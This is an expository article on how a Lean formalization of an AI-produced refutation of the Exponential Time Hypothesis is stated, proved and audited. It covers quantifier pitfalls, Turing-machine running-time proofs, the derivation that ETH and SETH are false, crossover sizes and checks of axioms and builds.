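In ETH, n is the number of variables. A Lean file could define it as the number of variables that occur in the clauses, the number that the formula declares, or the largest variable number. For a formula that declares 2,000 variables but uses only the 5th and the 1,000th, these are 2, 2,000 and 1,000. A larger n gives the algorithm more time, but this doesn't weaken the theorem as long as it covers formulas in which variables 1 to n all occur, because any other formula can be renumbered into that form before the algorithm runs.

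Unused variables matter in another way for exact counting, because each one doubles the count. The machine therefore needs the number of variables, which cannot be determined from the clauses alone.

The bound on tape space limits how the encoding can represent the number of variables. If the encoding wrote this number in binary, a formula with no clauses and 2^1000 variables would be a string of about 1,000 digits. Every assignment satisfies an empty formula, so the number of satisfying assignments is 2^(2^1000), which has 2^1000 + 1 binary digits. That does not fit on a tape whose length is polynomial in 1,000, and larger examples of the same kind would exceed any polynomial bound. A theorem that included such inputs and counted the output tape toward the space bound would be false. Since the theorem has a proof, its definitions must avoid this problem. The encoding might write the number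 of variables in unary or require every variable to occur, or the space bound might exclude the output.

In the theorem, n is the number of variables in the formula, even when the formula is a translation of another problem. Computational Complexity points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for Subset Sum or Traveling Salesman, whose best algorithms take roughly 2^(n/2) and 2^n steps, where n is the number of integers or cities. Translating these problems into 3-SAT creates so many variables that the saving disappears.

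The constants A, a and C may depend on k. This is enough to refute ETH, which concerns only k = 3, and SETH, which is false if there is a subexponential algorithm for each k separately. The manuscript does not claim the stronger theorem in which the constants do not depend on k.

However, A must not depend on the formula. If it could, A could be the number of steps that exhaustive search takes on that formula, and the bound would be trivial. The degree a must not grow with n either. With a = n, the supposedly polynomial factor would be L^n, which exceeds 2^n for any string longer than two symbols.

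The bound's behaviour for small n also matters, though O-notation on paper usually ignores it. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a classical proof about randomized algorithms that needs n^k·2^(−n) to be less than 1. For k = 2 this fails at n = 2, 3 and 4, so a Lean proof has to handle inputs of those lengths separately.

The logarithms in the ETH bound also create exceptions at small n. At n = 1, log n is 0, so log log n is undefined and the denominator √(log n) is 0. Mathlib sets both the logarithm of 0 and the result of division by 0 to 0 so that its functions are defined everywhere. If the Lean statement uses Mathlib's real logarithm without a correction, the exponent is 0 at n = 1. At n = 3 it is only about 0.025 times C, because log 3 is close to 1 and so log log 3 is close to 0.

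Such values are harmless. Exhaustive search takes at most 2^(n₀) times a polynomial for formulas with fewer than n₀ variables, and the constant A can absorb the factor 2^(n₀). A statement that holds only from some n₀ onward therefore refutes ETH just as well. But the threshold n₀ must be quantified before the formula, for the same reason that A must.

### A different machine for each n

The order of the quantifiers determines whether the theorem is about algorithms. If the Lean statement began "for every k and every n there is a machine" and then bounded the machine's running time on formulas with n variables, each machine would have to handle only one value of n. It could then look up the answers in a stored table.

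With three variables there are eight possible clauses that contain each variable once, either plain or negated. A formula either includes a given clause or doesn't, so there are 2^8 = 256 formulas, if one ignores the order of clauses and repeats. The table has 256 entries. (It happens to be a very regular table. Each of the eight clauses fails on exactly one assignment, so a formula with j different clauses has 8 − j satisfying assignments.)

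With four variables there are 32 possible clauses, so the table has 2^32 entries, about 4.3 billion. With 100 variables it has 2^1,293,600 entries. No one could build that machine, but it exists as a mathematical object, which is all that a theorem beginning "there is a machine" requires.

A Turing machine, the usual theoretical model of a computer, has a tape and a finite set of internal states. It can do the lookup quickly if it has a state for every set of clauses it might have read so far, plus some states for partly read clauses. After each clause, the machine moves to the state for the enlarged set. Its state at the end of the input corresponds to one entry in the table, and it writes down the count. Reading takes about L steps and writing takes at most n + 1, so time and tape are both polynomial, with constants that do not depend on n. The size of the table does not affect the bound,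 because the machine stores the table in its states and the theorem limits only steps and tape cells.

This would give polynomial time, and the ETH theorem requires only subexponential time, so the faulty statement would follow easily. The same method works for problems that no algorithm can solve. For each n, some machine correctly decides which n-bit programs eventually halt, because there are finitely many such programs and a table can hold the answers.

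Several other orders of the quantifiers lead to similar trouble:

| Order of the quantifiers | What would be enough to prove it |
|---|---|
| For every k, one machine and one set of constants work for every formula | A genuine subexponential counting algorithm |
| For every k and n, some machine works for every formula with n variables | A stored table |
| For every k, one machine works, with constants chosen for each formula | Exhaustive search |
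| For every formula, some machine works | A machine that prints one number |

Stored answers have undermined at least one real project, a P versus NP project listed in Reservoir, an index of Lean packages. Its developers had assumed certain limits on small logical formulas. They traced the project's failure to "fixed-slice truth-table hardwiring", which means building the answers for a single input length into a formula. The assumed limits applied to these formulas too and were false for them, and the project now contains Lean proofs that its earlier assumptions lead to a contradiction. In the ETH theorem, the same loophole would instead make the conclusion true for the wrong reason.

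Popular AI writes of the tape space used by "the machine", which suggests a single machine but does not settle the order of the quantifiers. Szeider's favourable judgement is stronger evidence, because a statement that allowed a new machine for each n would not be the intended result. The odd exponent also suggests a single machine. If a table were enough, there would be no reason to stop at a bound with (log log n)²/√(log n), which comes from balancing groups, summaries and derivatives in a real algorithm. But the exponent is only indirect evidence, since a long proof can establish more than its final theorem claims. The direct check is to see that the statement introduces the machine before n and the formula.

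### Measuring time by the length of the input

Measuring running time against L, the length of the input, would be a serious mistake for ETH, because exhaustive search is already subexponential in L. Complexity theorists usually do measure it this way, and for many questions it is the safest choice.

This is because distinct variables need distinct names. With 1,024 variables, a fixed-length binary name takes 10 bits. If every variable occurs at least once, the names alone take 10,240 bits, so n is at most L/10 and 2^n is at most 2^(L/10). With 2^20 variables, each name takes 20 bits and the bound is 2^(L/20). With 2^1000 variables, it is 2^(L/1000). The exponent divided by L therefore tends to zero as L grows, even though the algorithm still tries every assignment.

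The general proof is short. Ignoring rounding, n names of log₂ n bits each give n·log₂ n ≤ L. If n is at most √L, then 2^n is at most 2^(√L), which is clearly subexponential in L. If n is greater than √L, then log₂ n is greater than half of log₂ L, so n is less than 2L/log₂ L. In both cases n is O(L/log L). Checking one assignment takes polynomial time, so exhaustive search takes

2^(O(L/log L)) steps.

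(If some declared variables never occur, the machine tries only the values of the others and multiplies the result by 2 for each unused variable.)

If the exponent in the Lean theorem used L in place of n, it would be L·(log log L)²/√(log L). This is larger than L/log L by a factor of √(log L)·(log log L)², so exhaustive search would easily satisfy the bound. The theorem would still look much like the real one and describe the running time as subexponential, but the kernel would accept a proof that used none of the manuscript's ideas.

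The number of clauses, m, would have been a safe alternative to n, because by the Sparsification Lemma an algorithm that takes time 2^(o(m)) also refutes ETH. Bounding the time by 2^(o(L)), where L is the formula's bit length, would not be enough. A sparsified formula has bit length of order n·log n, so exhaustive search, which takes roughly 2^n time, already meets that bound.

In Popular AI's description, the running-time bound has n in the exponent and the input length L only in the polynomial factor, which is needed because the machine must at least read its input. This avoids the mistake if n in the Lean file is the number of variables, as it is in the manuscript. To confirm this, a reader has to trace the n in the exponent back to the definition of a formula and check that it never becomes the length of the encoded string.

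## Proving a running time for an actual machine

The theorem's bound counts steps, so the Lean formalization has to define a step and the machine that takes it. A complexity theory paper can describe an algorithm in words and state that each stage takes polynomial time, because readers know how to turn that description into a program. The formalization has to include a program for the machine and a proof that it halts with the correct answer within a stated number of steps.

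A Lean function that counts satisfying assignments by trying all of them takes only a few lines. Lean's logic treats two functions as equal if they give the same output for every input, so exhaustive search and OpenAI's algorithm define the same function. No theorem about that function can distinguish their running times. Running time is a property of a program, so the proof needs the program represented as an object whose individual instructions can be analyzed.

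This extra work can make a formal proof about an algorithm much longer than one in pure mathematics, even if the two proofs are the same length on paper. In *We have proof automation now*, Langley (2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system core whose developers proved their C code correct. They spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C. Langley expects language models to take over much of this work because, once the statement is right, it hardly matters what the proof looks like.

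### Adding two numbers on a Turing machine

A Turing machine has one or more tapes, each a row of cells with its own head. Every cell holds a symbol from a finite alphabet, and the machine is always in one of finitely many states. In each step, the machine reads the symbols under its heads and looks up its state and those symbols in a fixed table. The table entry gives the symbols to write, the next state, and whether each head moves one cell left, moves one cell right or stays put. The running time is the number of steps before the machine halts, and the space is the number of cells its heads visit.

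OpenAI's algorithm keeps a running total, so its machine has to add. Suppose two tapes hold one n-bit number each, lowest bit first, with a marker in front. The machine adds column by column, as in school arithmetic, and its state records the carry. The sum overwrites the second number. For 6 + 3, the first tape holds 0, 1, 1 and the second holds 1, 1, 0:

| Step | Carry before | Symbols read | Bit written | Carry after |
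|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | blank and blank | 1 | none |

The written bits, read from the bottom up, are 1001, which is 9 in binary. The heads then have to return to the start, where the next subroutine begins. The machine takes n steps for the columns, one for the last carry, n to go back to the marker and one to step off it, which makes 2n + 2.

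A programmer would test this on a few examples and move on. A formal proof needs a statement that holds after every step. Call the original numbers a and b. After i steps, with i at most n, let s be the number in the first i cells of the second tape and c the carry. Then

(a mod 2^i) + (b mod 2^i) = s + c·2^i,

where "mod 2^i" keeps the lowest i bits. After two steps of the example, this is 2 + 3 = 1 + 1·4. The proof is an induction on i, with eight cases for the two bits and the carry.

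The equation alone is too weak for the induction. The proof must also show that both heads are at cell i + 1, that the first tape still holds a, and that the rest of the second tape still holds the unread bits of b. If the machine has ten tapes, the proof must also show that the adder leaves the other eight unchanged.

Next, the adder runs inside a loop. If N rounds take at most p steps each, the loop takes at most N·p steps, plus the steps needed to keep track of the rounds. In OpenAI's algorithm N is subexponential and p should be polynomial, but p depends on how long the numbers have become. Squaring a number, for example, takes time polynomial in its length but roughly doubles that length. Starting from 2, n squarings give 2^(2^n), which has 2^n + 1 binary digits. A formal proof therefore needs a bound on the length of every number at every stage.

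The number of steps also depends on the machine's layout. If both numbers are on one tape, one after the other, the head has to travel from each bit to the matching bit of the other number and back. This takes about 2n² steps, so adding two 100-bit numbers takes about 20,000 steps instead of 202.

### What others had formalized

Mathlib has contained Turing machines for years. It defines three models, one of which uses several stacks instead of tapes, and relates them by translating programs from one to another. A file of a few hundred lines defines what it means for a stack machine to compute a function in polynomial time. For a long time, its only example was the identity function. As late as 2025, the file still listed as unproved the fact that running two polynomial-time programs one after the other takes polynomial time. Anyone who started from Mathlib's definitions would have had to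 write almost all the subroutines themselves.

The closest earlier work concerns the Cook–Levin theorem. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a machine can check in polynomial time, and the theorem states that every problem in NP has a polynomial-time translation into SAT. The proof encodes every step of a machine's computation in one formula. Formalizing it requires a machine model and a proof that some program produces this formula in polynomial time.

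Lennard Gäher and Fabian Kunze formalized the theorem in 2021 in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. They measured time in L, a minimal functional language in which each step applies a function to an argument. A tool converted ordinary Coq functions into L and helped derive their running times, so Gäher and Kunze did not have to program the translation into SAT on a Turing machine. Their proof uses Turing machines as an intermediate stage between L and formulas.

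*The Cook-Levin theorem* (Balbach, 2025), written in the proof assistant Isabelle, uses Turing machines throughout. It follows a textbook by Sanjeev Arora and Boaz Barak, and defines deterministic machines with several tapes, the classes P and NP, and polynomial-time translations between problems. Balbach first proves that a two-tape machine can carry out any polynomial-time computation "obliviously", meaning that its head movements depend only on the length of the input. The head positions are then known in advance, which makes the formula for the computation much simpler. A second machine writes out that formula in polynomial time.

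Later Isabelle work reuses Balbach's machines to prove that no machine decides satisfiability in a constant number of steps. After C steps, a machine has read at most the first C + 1 cells of its input, and whether a formula is satisfiable can depend on later cells. An informal proof can state this in one line, but the formal proof must first show that a head moves at most one cell per step.

*Complexitylib*, a Lean library built on Mathlib, also contains the Cook–Levin theorem, for both SAT and 3-SAT. It uses multi-tape machines and has no "sorry" and no axioms of its own. Its constructions are given an exact bound before an asymptotic one, so the constants are explicit. The library also proves Cobham's theorem, which characterizes the polynomial-time functions without reference to machines, as those built from a few basic functions by composition and a form of recursion that limits the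 length of the results. This limit rules out the rapid growth produced by repeated squaring.

In *A Nondeterministic Multitape Turing Machine Substrate*, Salamon and Wehar (2026) store the number of tapes as ordinary data instead of building it into the machine's type in Isabelle. A single theorem can then cover machines with any number of tapes, which is convenient for proving that a one-tape machine can simulate a multitape one.

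These libraries supply definitions and basic theorems, but OpenAI's counting algorithm is a much more complicated program than a Cook–Levin translation, which writes down a formula with a regular pattern. The algorithm rewrites formulas, enumerates groups and summaries, and interpolates with exact fractions, and each of these parts needs its own correctness proof and running-time bound.

### The machine in OpenAI's proof

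Popular AI's description of the scope note mentions a tape but does not name the machine model, explain how the algorithm became a program for that machine, or give the number of lines.

Novaknown adds that the Lean proof counts steps on a theoretical machine, whereas the manuscript states its running time for a model of an ordinary computer. In such a model, a program can go directly to any numbered memory location. Alkan (2026), in *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict*, reports that OpenAI had not formalized the step from its own machine to a standard one. OpenAI's machine is therefore probably a tape machine that differs in some detail from the textbook version.

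There are two common ways to get from an algorithm to a machine: assemble the machine from subroutines such as the adder, or write the algorithm in a small programming language and prove once that a compiler turns every program in that language into a machine without slowing it down too much. Either would support the theorem. The translation can be inefficient, because the bound allows any polynomial factor in the length of the input.

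The formalization's size is also hard to infer from the single day OpenAI's model took to write it. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem grew by more than a million lines a day, so a one-day formalization could be short or run to more than a million lines.

Carlos Toledo pointed out on October 26 that the step from the theoretical machine to an ordinary computer was informal. According to Alkan, outside researchers used Lean to close the gap to a standard machine between November 2 and 5. Novaknown reports that on November 6 Toledo published checks that close the gap for both OpenAI's and Anthropic's proofs, along with a machine-checked running-time bound for a model of an ordinary computer. According to Toledo's records, however, a few connecting steps are still in prose, the checked proofs are modified copies of the companies' files, and AI agents running Claude wrote the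 connection.

The prose steps are not a serious weakness if they only transfer the bound from a Turing machine to an ordinary computer, because that is the easy direction. A computer can keep the tape in memory and imitate each step with a few instructions, plus a little extra time for long addresses. A formal bound for a Turing machine therefore gives nearly the same bound for a computer.

### Moving to another machine

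Even on one kind of machine, the exact number of steps means little. A machine with a larger alphabet can pack c symbols into each cell and simulate c steps at a time. A version of this theorem in Isabelle bounds the new running time by

2·⌈L/c⌉ + 8·⌈T/c⌉ + 4,

where T is the old running time, L the length of the input before packing, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 80 symbols to a cell, a computation of a million steps on an input of 1,000 symbols takes at most 100,030 steps. Complexity theorists therefore ignore constant factors.

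Changing the number of tapes can slow a machine by more than a constant factor. A one-tape machine can simulate several tapes by storing in each cell a symbol from every original tape, along with marks for any original heads at that position. For each step of the original machine, it sweeps across the used part of the tape to collect the marked symbols, then sweeps back to make the changes. After T steps, no head is more than T cells from its start, so each sweep takes at most about T steps and the whole simulation takes at most a constant times T². For example, a run of 1,000 steps can become a run of a few million.

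Write g(n) for C·n·(log log n)²/√(log n), the exponent in the Lean theorem. Squaring the whole bound gives

(A·L^a·2^(g(n)))² = A²·L^(2a)·2^(2·g(n)).

Squaring the bound keeps the first part polynomial in L and doubles the exponent. Since g(n)/n tends to zero, 2·g(n)/n does too, so the squared bound is still subexponential. The same holds for any other fixed power. By contrast, squaring an ordinary exponential bound such as 2^(n/2) gives 2^n, which is no better than exhaustive search.

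OpenAI's theorem also bounds the tape by a polynomial in L, so each sweep covers only polynomially many cells. The one-tape machine then takes T times a polynomial, so the exponent g(n) does not change and the factor of two is unnecessary.

Such changes don't affect ETH either. According to *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), its original form rules out running times of 2^(cn)·L^(O(1)), including the polynomial factor, for some constant c. Suppose this holds for one-tape machines. If a machine with several tapes took time 2^(cn/2)·L^(O(1)), a one-tape machine could simulate it in time 2^(cn)·L^(O(1)), which is ruled out. So ETH also holds for machines with several tapes, with c/2 in place of c. Since one tape is a special case of several, ETH is true for both kinds of machine or for neither.

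In a May 2026 thread that includes comments by crei (2026), contributors to CSLib, a Lean library for computer science, discussed how to make such transfers routine. The idea is to prove that one function runs fast on a model of an ordinary computer and another runs fast on a Turing machine, then combine the two results. This works if each model can simulate the other with a polynomial slowdown. Space bounds smaller than the input need extra care, but this does not affect OpenAI's space bound, which is polynomial.

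The argument breaks down if a single step can do too much. Suppose a machine could combine two numbers of any length, bit by bit, in one step. A number with 2^n bits can hold a formula's value under every assignment at once. With three variables and the assignments in the order 000, 001 and so on up to 111, x becomes 00001111, y becomes 00110011 and z becomes 01010101. The three clauses of the example

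(x ∨ y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ y ∨ ¬z) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z)

become 01111111, 11111011 and 11101111. Combining them with "and" gives 01101011, whose five ones are the five satisfying assignments. Each "or", "and" or "not" costs one step, and the starting patterns are also quick to build if the machine can shift and copy numbers of any length. Such a machine would solve 3-SAT in polynomially many steps, but each step would do an exponential amount of work.

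A reader of the Lean definitions must therefore check that the alphabet and the set of states are finite and that each step changes only a fixed number of cells. Szeider judged the statement correct, which implies that the definitions meet these conditions. The November formalizations are stronger evidence because they derive a bound for a standard machine, which allows no such shortcut.

The theorem allows a polynomial increase in the number of steps but not in n, the number of variables. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, by Carmen Strassle and Bernardo Subercaseaux, shows a case where even a logarithmic factor is too much. A nondeterministic machine may choose between several moves at each step. To simulate t of its steps on an ordinary machine, one could translate the computation into a 3-CNF formula and run the new algorithm on it. The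 best known translation produces on the order of t·log t variables and clauses. With that many variables, the exponent n/√(log n) is about t·√(log t), which is larger than t, so this method gives no subexponential simulation. Strassle and Subercaseaux obtain one by using circuit-CSPs, a broader class of constraint problems, instead of 3-SAT.

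## Checking that the Lean theorem implies the hypothesis is false

The Lean theorem bounds the time needed to count satisfying assignments, whereas ETH concerns the time needed to decide whether one exists. The derivation showing that the theorem implies ETH is false is short enough to check by hand. It uses only the theorem's bound on running time, not its bound on tape space.

### From counting to deciding

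Set k = 3. The theorem then provides one machine M that counts the satisfying assignments of any 3-CNF formula within

A·L^a·2^(C·n·(log log n)²/√(log n))

steps, where L is the length of the encoded formula and A, a and C are constants. To decide satisfiability, run M and scan its output for a 1. The output has at most n + 1 binary digits, so the scan adds only about n steps.

The next step removes L from the time bound. ETH measures time by n alone, but a formula with ten variables could repeat the same clause 2^1000 times, and no algorithm could read it in a number of steps that depends only on n. A precise version of ETH therefore has to allow a factor polynomial in L or exclude repeated clauses. If it allows the factor, A·L^a can stay. Brunner and colleagues exclude repeated clauses, which leaves at most a constant times n^k clauses.

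For k = 3 the exact number is easy to find. A clause with one variable has 2 possible forms, one with two variables has 4, and one with three has 8. So n variables allow

2n + 4·n(n − 1)/2 + 8·n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6

different clauses, which is never more than 2n³. (This leaves out clauses that contain both a variable and its negation, since they are always true.) With 100 variables there are 1,313,600. A literal takes about log₂ n bits if the encoding writes variable numbers in binary, and at most about n symbols if it writes them in unary. In both cases L is at most a constant times n⁴, so A·L^a is at most a constant times n^(4a), or 2^(4a·log₂ n).

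This adds 4a·log₂ n to the exponent, which soon becomes negligible compared with n. If a were 10, the added term would be 0.4·n at n = 1,000 and 0.0008·n at n = 1,000,000. The main part of the exponent shrinks much more slowly relative to n. With natural logarithms and C = 1, it is still about 1.9·n at n = 1,000,000, so the theorem's bound at that size is worse than that of exhaustive search.

### Why the exponent is small enough

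It remains to show that (log log n)²/√(log n) tends to zero. Base-2 logarithms and values of n of the form 2^(2^j) make this easy to see, because log₂ n is then 2^j and log₂ log₂ n is j. The fraction becomes

j²/2^(j/2).

Increasing j by 1 multiplies the fraction by (1 + 1/j)²/√2. From j = 10 onward this factor is at most 0.86, so the fraction shrinks by at least 14% at every step and tends to zero. It also falls steadily between these values of n. The manuscript uses natural logarithms, which change the fraction by a factor that approaches 0.58, so the limit is still zero.

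Let c be any positive constant. For all sufficiently large n, the main part of the exponent and the part from the polynomial factor are each below cn/2, so M, including the final scan, decides 3-SAT in fewer than 2^(cn) steps. Therefore no positive c satisfies ETH, and ETH is false.

A "sufficiently large" n can be very large. For c = 0.01 and C = 1, the main part first drops below cn/2 around j = 36, when n has about 20.7 billion decimal digits. This doesn't invalidate the proof, because ETH concerns growth as n tends to infinity.

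### Why SETH falls too

SETH implies ETH, so SETH is false as well, but the Lean theorem also refutes it directly. With ε = 1/2, SETH requires some k for which k-SAT cannot be solved in time 2^(n/2). No such k exists, because for each k the theorem gives an algorithm that takes fewer than 2^(n/2) steps once n is large enough. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the published algorithms.

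The direct argument works because the formal theorem covers k-SAT for every fixed k. To refute SETH from a theorem about 3-SAT alone, we would also need the proof that SETH implies ETH.

A larger k allows more clauses, on the order of n^k, and may increase the constants. The theorem doesn't limit how fast the constants grow with k, so it leaves a related conjecture open. That conjecture, which Brunner and colleagues attribute to Cygan and others, is that satisfiability for clauses of any length has no algorithm with running time 2^((1−ε)n)·m^(O(1)), where m is the number of clauses. These clauses can contain all n variables, so no fixed k covers every formula.

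Majdoddin points out that the disproof also refutes the Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis of Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams. Max-3-SAT asks for the largest number of clauses that an assignment can satisfy. The hypothesis is that for every ε there is a constant d such that solving Max-3-SAT on formulas with n variables and dn clauses takes time at least 2^((1−ε)n). A circuit that tests whether exactly i clauses hold can be translated into a 3-CNF formula with a constant times n variables. Any subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT can then test each i in turn, so the weaker bound proved in Lean is enough.

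### Why P versus NP is untouched

If P equalled NP, 3-SAT would have a polynomial-time algorithm and ETH would be false. But ETH being false does not imply that P equals NP, because an algorithm can be subexponential and much slower than any polynomial-time algorithm. Popular AI gives 2^(√n) as an example, and OpenAI's algorithm is far slower than that.

A polynomial running time n^b equals 2^(b·log₂ n). At j = 20, log₂ n is about a million, so the exponent of 2 is about a million times b. The exponent in the Lean theorem, with its constant set to 1, is 0.39·n, where n has 315,653 decimal digits.

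The theorem does not give time 2^(n^0.99). That would require dividing the exponent n by n^0.01, but the theorem divides it by less than √(log n), which grows much more slowly. Brunner and colleagues use this gap to recover many of the lower bounds that depended on ETH. They prove that the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt conjectured in 1990, is equivalent to the claim that 3-SAT cannot be solved in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any ε greater than 0. The manuscript's bound and Lean's are both consistent with that claim.

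Speeding up other NP problems by translating them into 3-SAT would require a much faster 3-SAT algorithm. Suppose a translation turns a problem of size N into a formula with n = N² variables. Even an algorithm with running time 2^(√n) would take 2^N steps, which may be no better than exhaustive search on the original problem. Fortnow explains on the blog Computational Complexity that speeding up every NP problem this way would require a 3-SAT exponent of n^(o(1)), which is below every fixed positive power of n. OpenAI's exponent is far larger than that.

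### The manuscript's bound and Lean's

OpenAI is open about the extra log log n in Lean's exponent: Novaknown quotes the scope note as saying that "the October 25 manuscript gives the sharper time bound." With base-2 logarithms, n = 2^(2^j) and all hidden constants set to 1, the exponents divided by n are:

| j | n | Lean: j²/2^(j/2) | Manuscript: j/2^(j/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 4 | 1 |
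| 8 | 2^256 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 2^4,096 | 2.25 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 2^65,536 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 2^1,048,576 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| 24 | 2^16,777,216 | 0.14 | 0.006 |

A value of 1 corresponds to exhaustive search. The manuscript's bound is better than exhaustive search once n passes 65,536, but Lean's bound is better only once n passes 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits. At j = 20, Lean's bound roughly matches the best algorithm known before October, which takes about 2^(0.39n) time, and the manuscript's exponent is 20 times smaller.

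These crossovers are illustrations rather than actual running times, because they depend heavily on hidden constants. A constant of 2 in both exponents would move the manuscript's crossover from 65,536 to 2^256 and Lean's from 2^65,536 to about 2^520,000. With natural logarithms and a constant of 1, Lean's crossover falls to about 10^2390.

The constants in the manuscript's proof are much larger than 2. Dias and Lima extracted one from Appendix D for random 3-CNF formulas with 4.26 clauses per variable, close to the density at which such formulas typically stop being satisfiable. The exponent in the time bound for these formulas is C·n/√(log n) with C about 600,000, so the guaranteed time stays above 2^n until n exceeds about 2^(5.3·10^11). The Lean theorem doesn't specify a constant, because its O-notation means only that some constant exists.

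The kernel did not check the bound OpenAI announced, a mismatch that Novaknown emphasizes, but the extra log log n in the Lean theorem rarely matters for refuting conjectures. Brunner and colleagues mention a family of hypotheses, proposed by Li, that no algorithm decides satisfiability for formulas of length L in time 2^(L/(log L)^c). The new algorithms refute these hypotheses for every c below 1/2 and leave the rest open. The bound proved in Lean refutes exactly the same ones, because any fixed positive power of log L eventually outgrows (log log L)².

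### Szeider's note

Szeider's note of October 27 is mainly about the size at which the manuscript's algorithms first do something other than exhaustive search. The crossovers above are instead the sizes at which the proven running time falls below 2^n. An algorithm can stop relying on exhaustive search at a much smaller size than the one at which it can be proven faster.

The algorithm tests each input to decide whether to use its new method. Szeider calculated the smallest input sizes that pass these tests under the manuscript's parameter choices. The manuscript does not state these sizes. A short Python script published with the note reproduces them in exact integer arithmetic, because they are too large for ordinary floating-point numbers, which have a maximum of about 10^308.

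This is how Szeider obtained the limits of 2^(10^10) variables for the main text and 2^131071 variables and clauses for Appendix D. Majdoddin gives the first limit more precisely as 2^(1.09·10^10). Writing that number in binary would take about 1.4 gigabytes.

The exponent in the second limit is one less than 2^17 because the algorithm rounds the base-2 logarithm of n + m up to a whole number.

Analysts disagree about whether the proof for Appendix D needs even larger inputs. Let λ be the rounded logarithm and u be λ/2^17 rounded down. The manuscript lists the condition λ^(4/5) ≤ u, which, as Dias and Lima note, holds at the start of the recursion only if λ is at least 2^85. Majdoddin reports that another analyst, Tulsyan, treats this condition as a requirement of the proof, which would push the crossover beyond 2^(2^85). Majdoddin disregards the condition because its only purpose is to make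 2^u larger than certain fixed powers of λ, and a u of a few hundred is enough for that. The behaviour for large n is the same under either reading, so the disagreement does not affect the result about ETH.

The derivation above assumes that n is the number of variables and that one machine handles all formulas, so it depends on Szeider's verdict that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound. Szeider is well placed to judge this, having published algorithms for counting satisfying assignments with Marko Samer in 2010. But his verdict is one expert's reading, completed within a day of the announcement. It also does not show that his size limits apply to the Lean proof, whose machine may switch methods at different sizes.

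### No practical speed-up

The manuscript's algorithms try every assignment on any input that fits in a computer's memory, so on those inputs they are slower than methods programmers already use. Dias and Lima counted the satisfying assignments of 100 standard benchmark formulas, each with 20 variables and 91 clauses. Exhaustive search took 0.78 seconds on average. Variable elimination, a standard method that removes one variable at a time and stores partial counts in tables, gave the same counts in 0.004 seconds.

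With 50 variables, exhaustive search has to try 2^50 assignments, about a million billion. Variable elimination is also difficult on benchmark formulas of this size, because it would need tables with at least 2^34 entries. Existing counting programs still handle these formulas routinely by splitting them into independent parts and storing each part's count for reuse.

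## Rebuilding the proof and checking its axioms

The refutation of ETH depends on the Lean theorem having a complete proof. Anyone with a large enough computer can check this without understanding the algorithm, by compiling OpenAI's files and running other programs on the result. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes the main checks, from least to most strict.

### Fetching and building the files

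An auditor first records the commit, which identifies one exact version of the repository, because OpenAI can change the files later. In a Lean project, `lean-toolchain` specifies the Lean version, and `lake-manifest.json` lists the exact versions of Mathlib and any other libraries. The auditor should install those versions rather than the latest ones.

Someone who uses the wrong version of Lean could mistake a change in Lean for a flaw in the proof. For *The Footprint Moved*, the site Artificial Wasteland retested 26 of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of them, but two no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean, and for eight theorems Lean reported an axiom that was not listed on their pages. One three-line file about even numbers uses two axioms under Lean 4.35.0 and three under 4.36.0, because the newer release finds a different proof of a routine fact in its library.

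The command `lake build` then compiles the project. Compiling also runs code from the project, because Lean lets authors write their own proof procedures. Such code could delete files or tamper with later checks, so the build should run in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who writes Xena, used a sandbox when Anthropic asked him to look at its formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. His machine ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he saw it compile. Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the project compiled there.

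A build without errors or warnings normally means that the kernel has accepted every proof, but an author can get around this. *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by the pseudonymous writer Sonny, contains seven tiny files that all compile. One correctly proves that 2 + 2 = 4. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one appears to prove that 1 is prime. Of these six false files, one skips the kernel, two use an axiom or a placeholder, and three change what the symbols or definitions mean. The checks below expose the first three. The other three pass every automated test, so a person has to find them by reading the statement.

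### Placeholders and axioms

Searching the files for "sorry" takes seconds, but it also finds the word in harmless comments and misses the synonym `admit` and any placeholder in a library outside the project.

A better test is the command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of the final theorem. Lean then goes back through everything the theorem depends on and lists the axioms it finds. Because Lean treats "sorry" as an axiom called `sorryAx`, an unfinished proof anywhere in the chain shows up in the list. Three axioms are standard:

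- `propext`, propositional extensionality, makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` supplies an element of any nonempty type, without a rule for finding it.
- `Quot.sound`, quotient soundness, concerns grouping objects into classes. If formulas that differ only in the order of their clauses count as related, for example, it makes the classes of two such formulas equal.

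Ordinary mathematics uses all three axioms. In a theorem about an algorithm, choice only allows the proof to refer to something that exists, and it cannot reduce the number of steps a machine takes.

Logicians know fairly precisely what trusting Lean's logic requires someone to believe. Werner and Carneiro showed that this logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory, ZFC, is consistent with the added assumption that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, a kind of very large infinite set. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) show that Lean and this extended set theory prove the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which are statements about natural numbers and sets of them. Numbers can encode formulas and machines, so "ETH is false" is such a statement, and a Lean proof of it guarantees that a proof exists in the extended set theory too.

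Any further axiom needs an explanation. An author can prove anything by assuming it:

```
axiom shortcut : 2 + 2 = 5
theorem surprise : 2 + 2 = 5 := shortcut

#print axioms surprise
-- 'surprise' depends on axioms: [shortcut]
```

The kernel is right to accept this theorem, because it does follow from the axiom.

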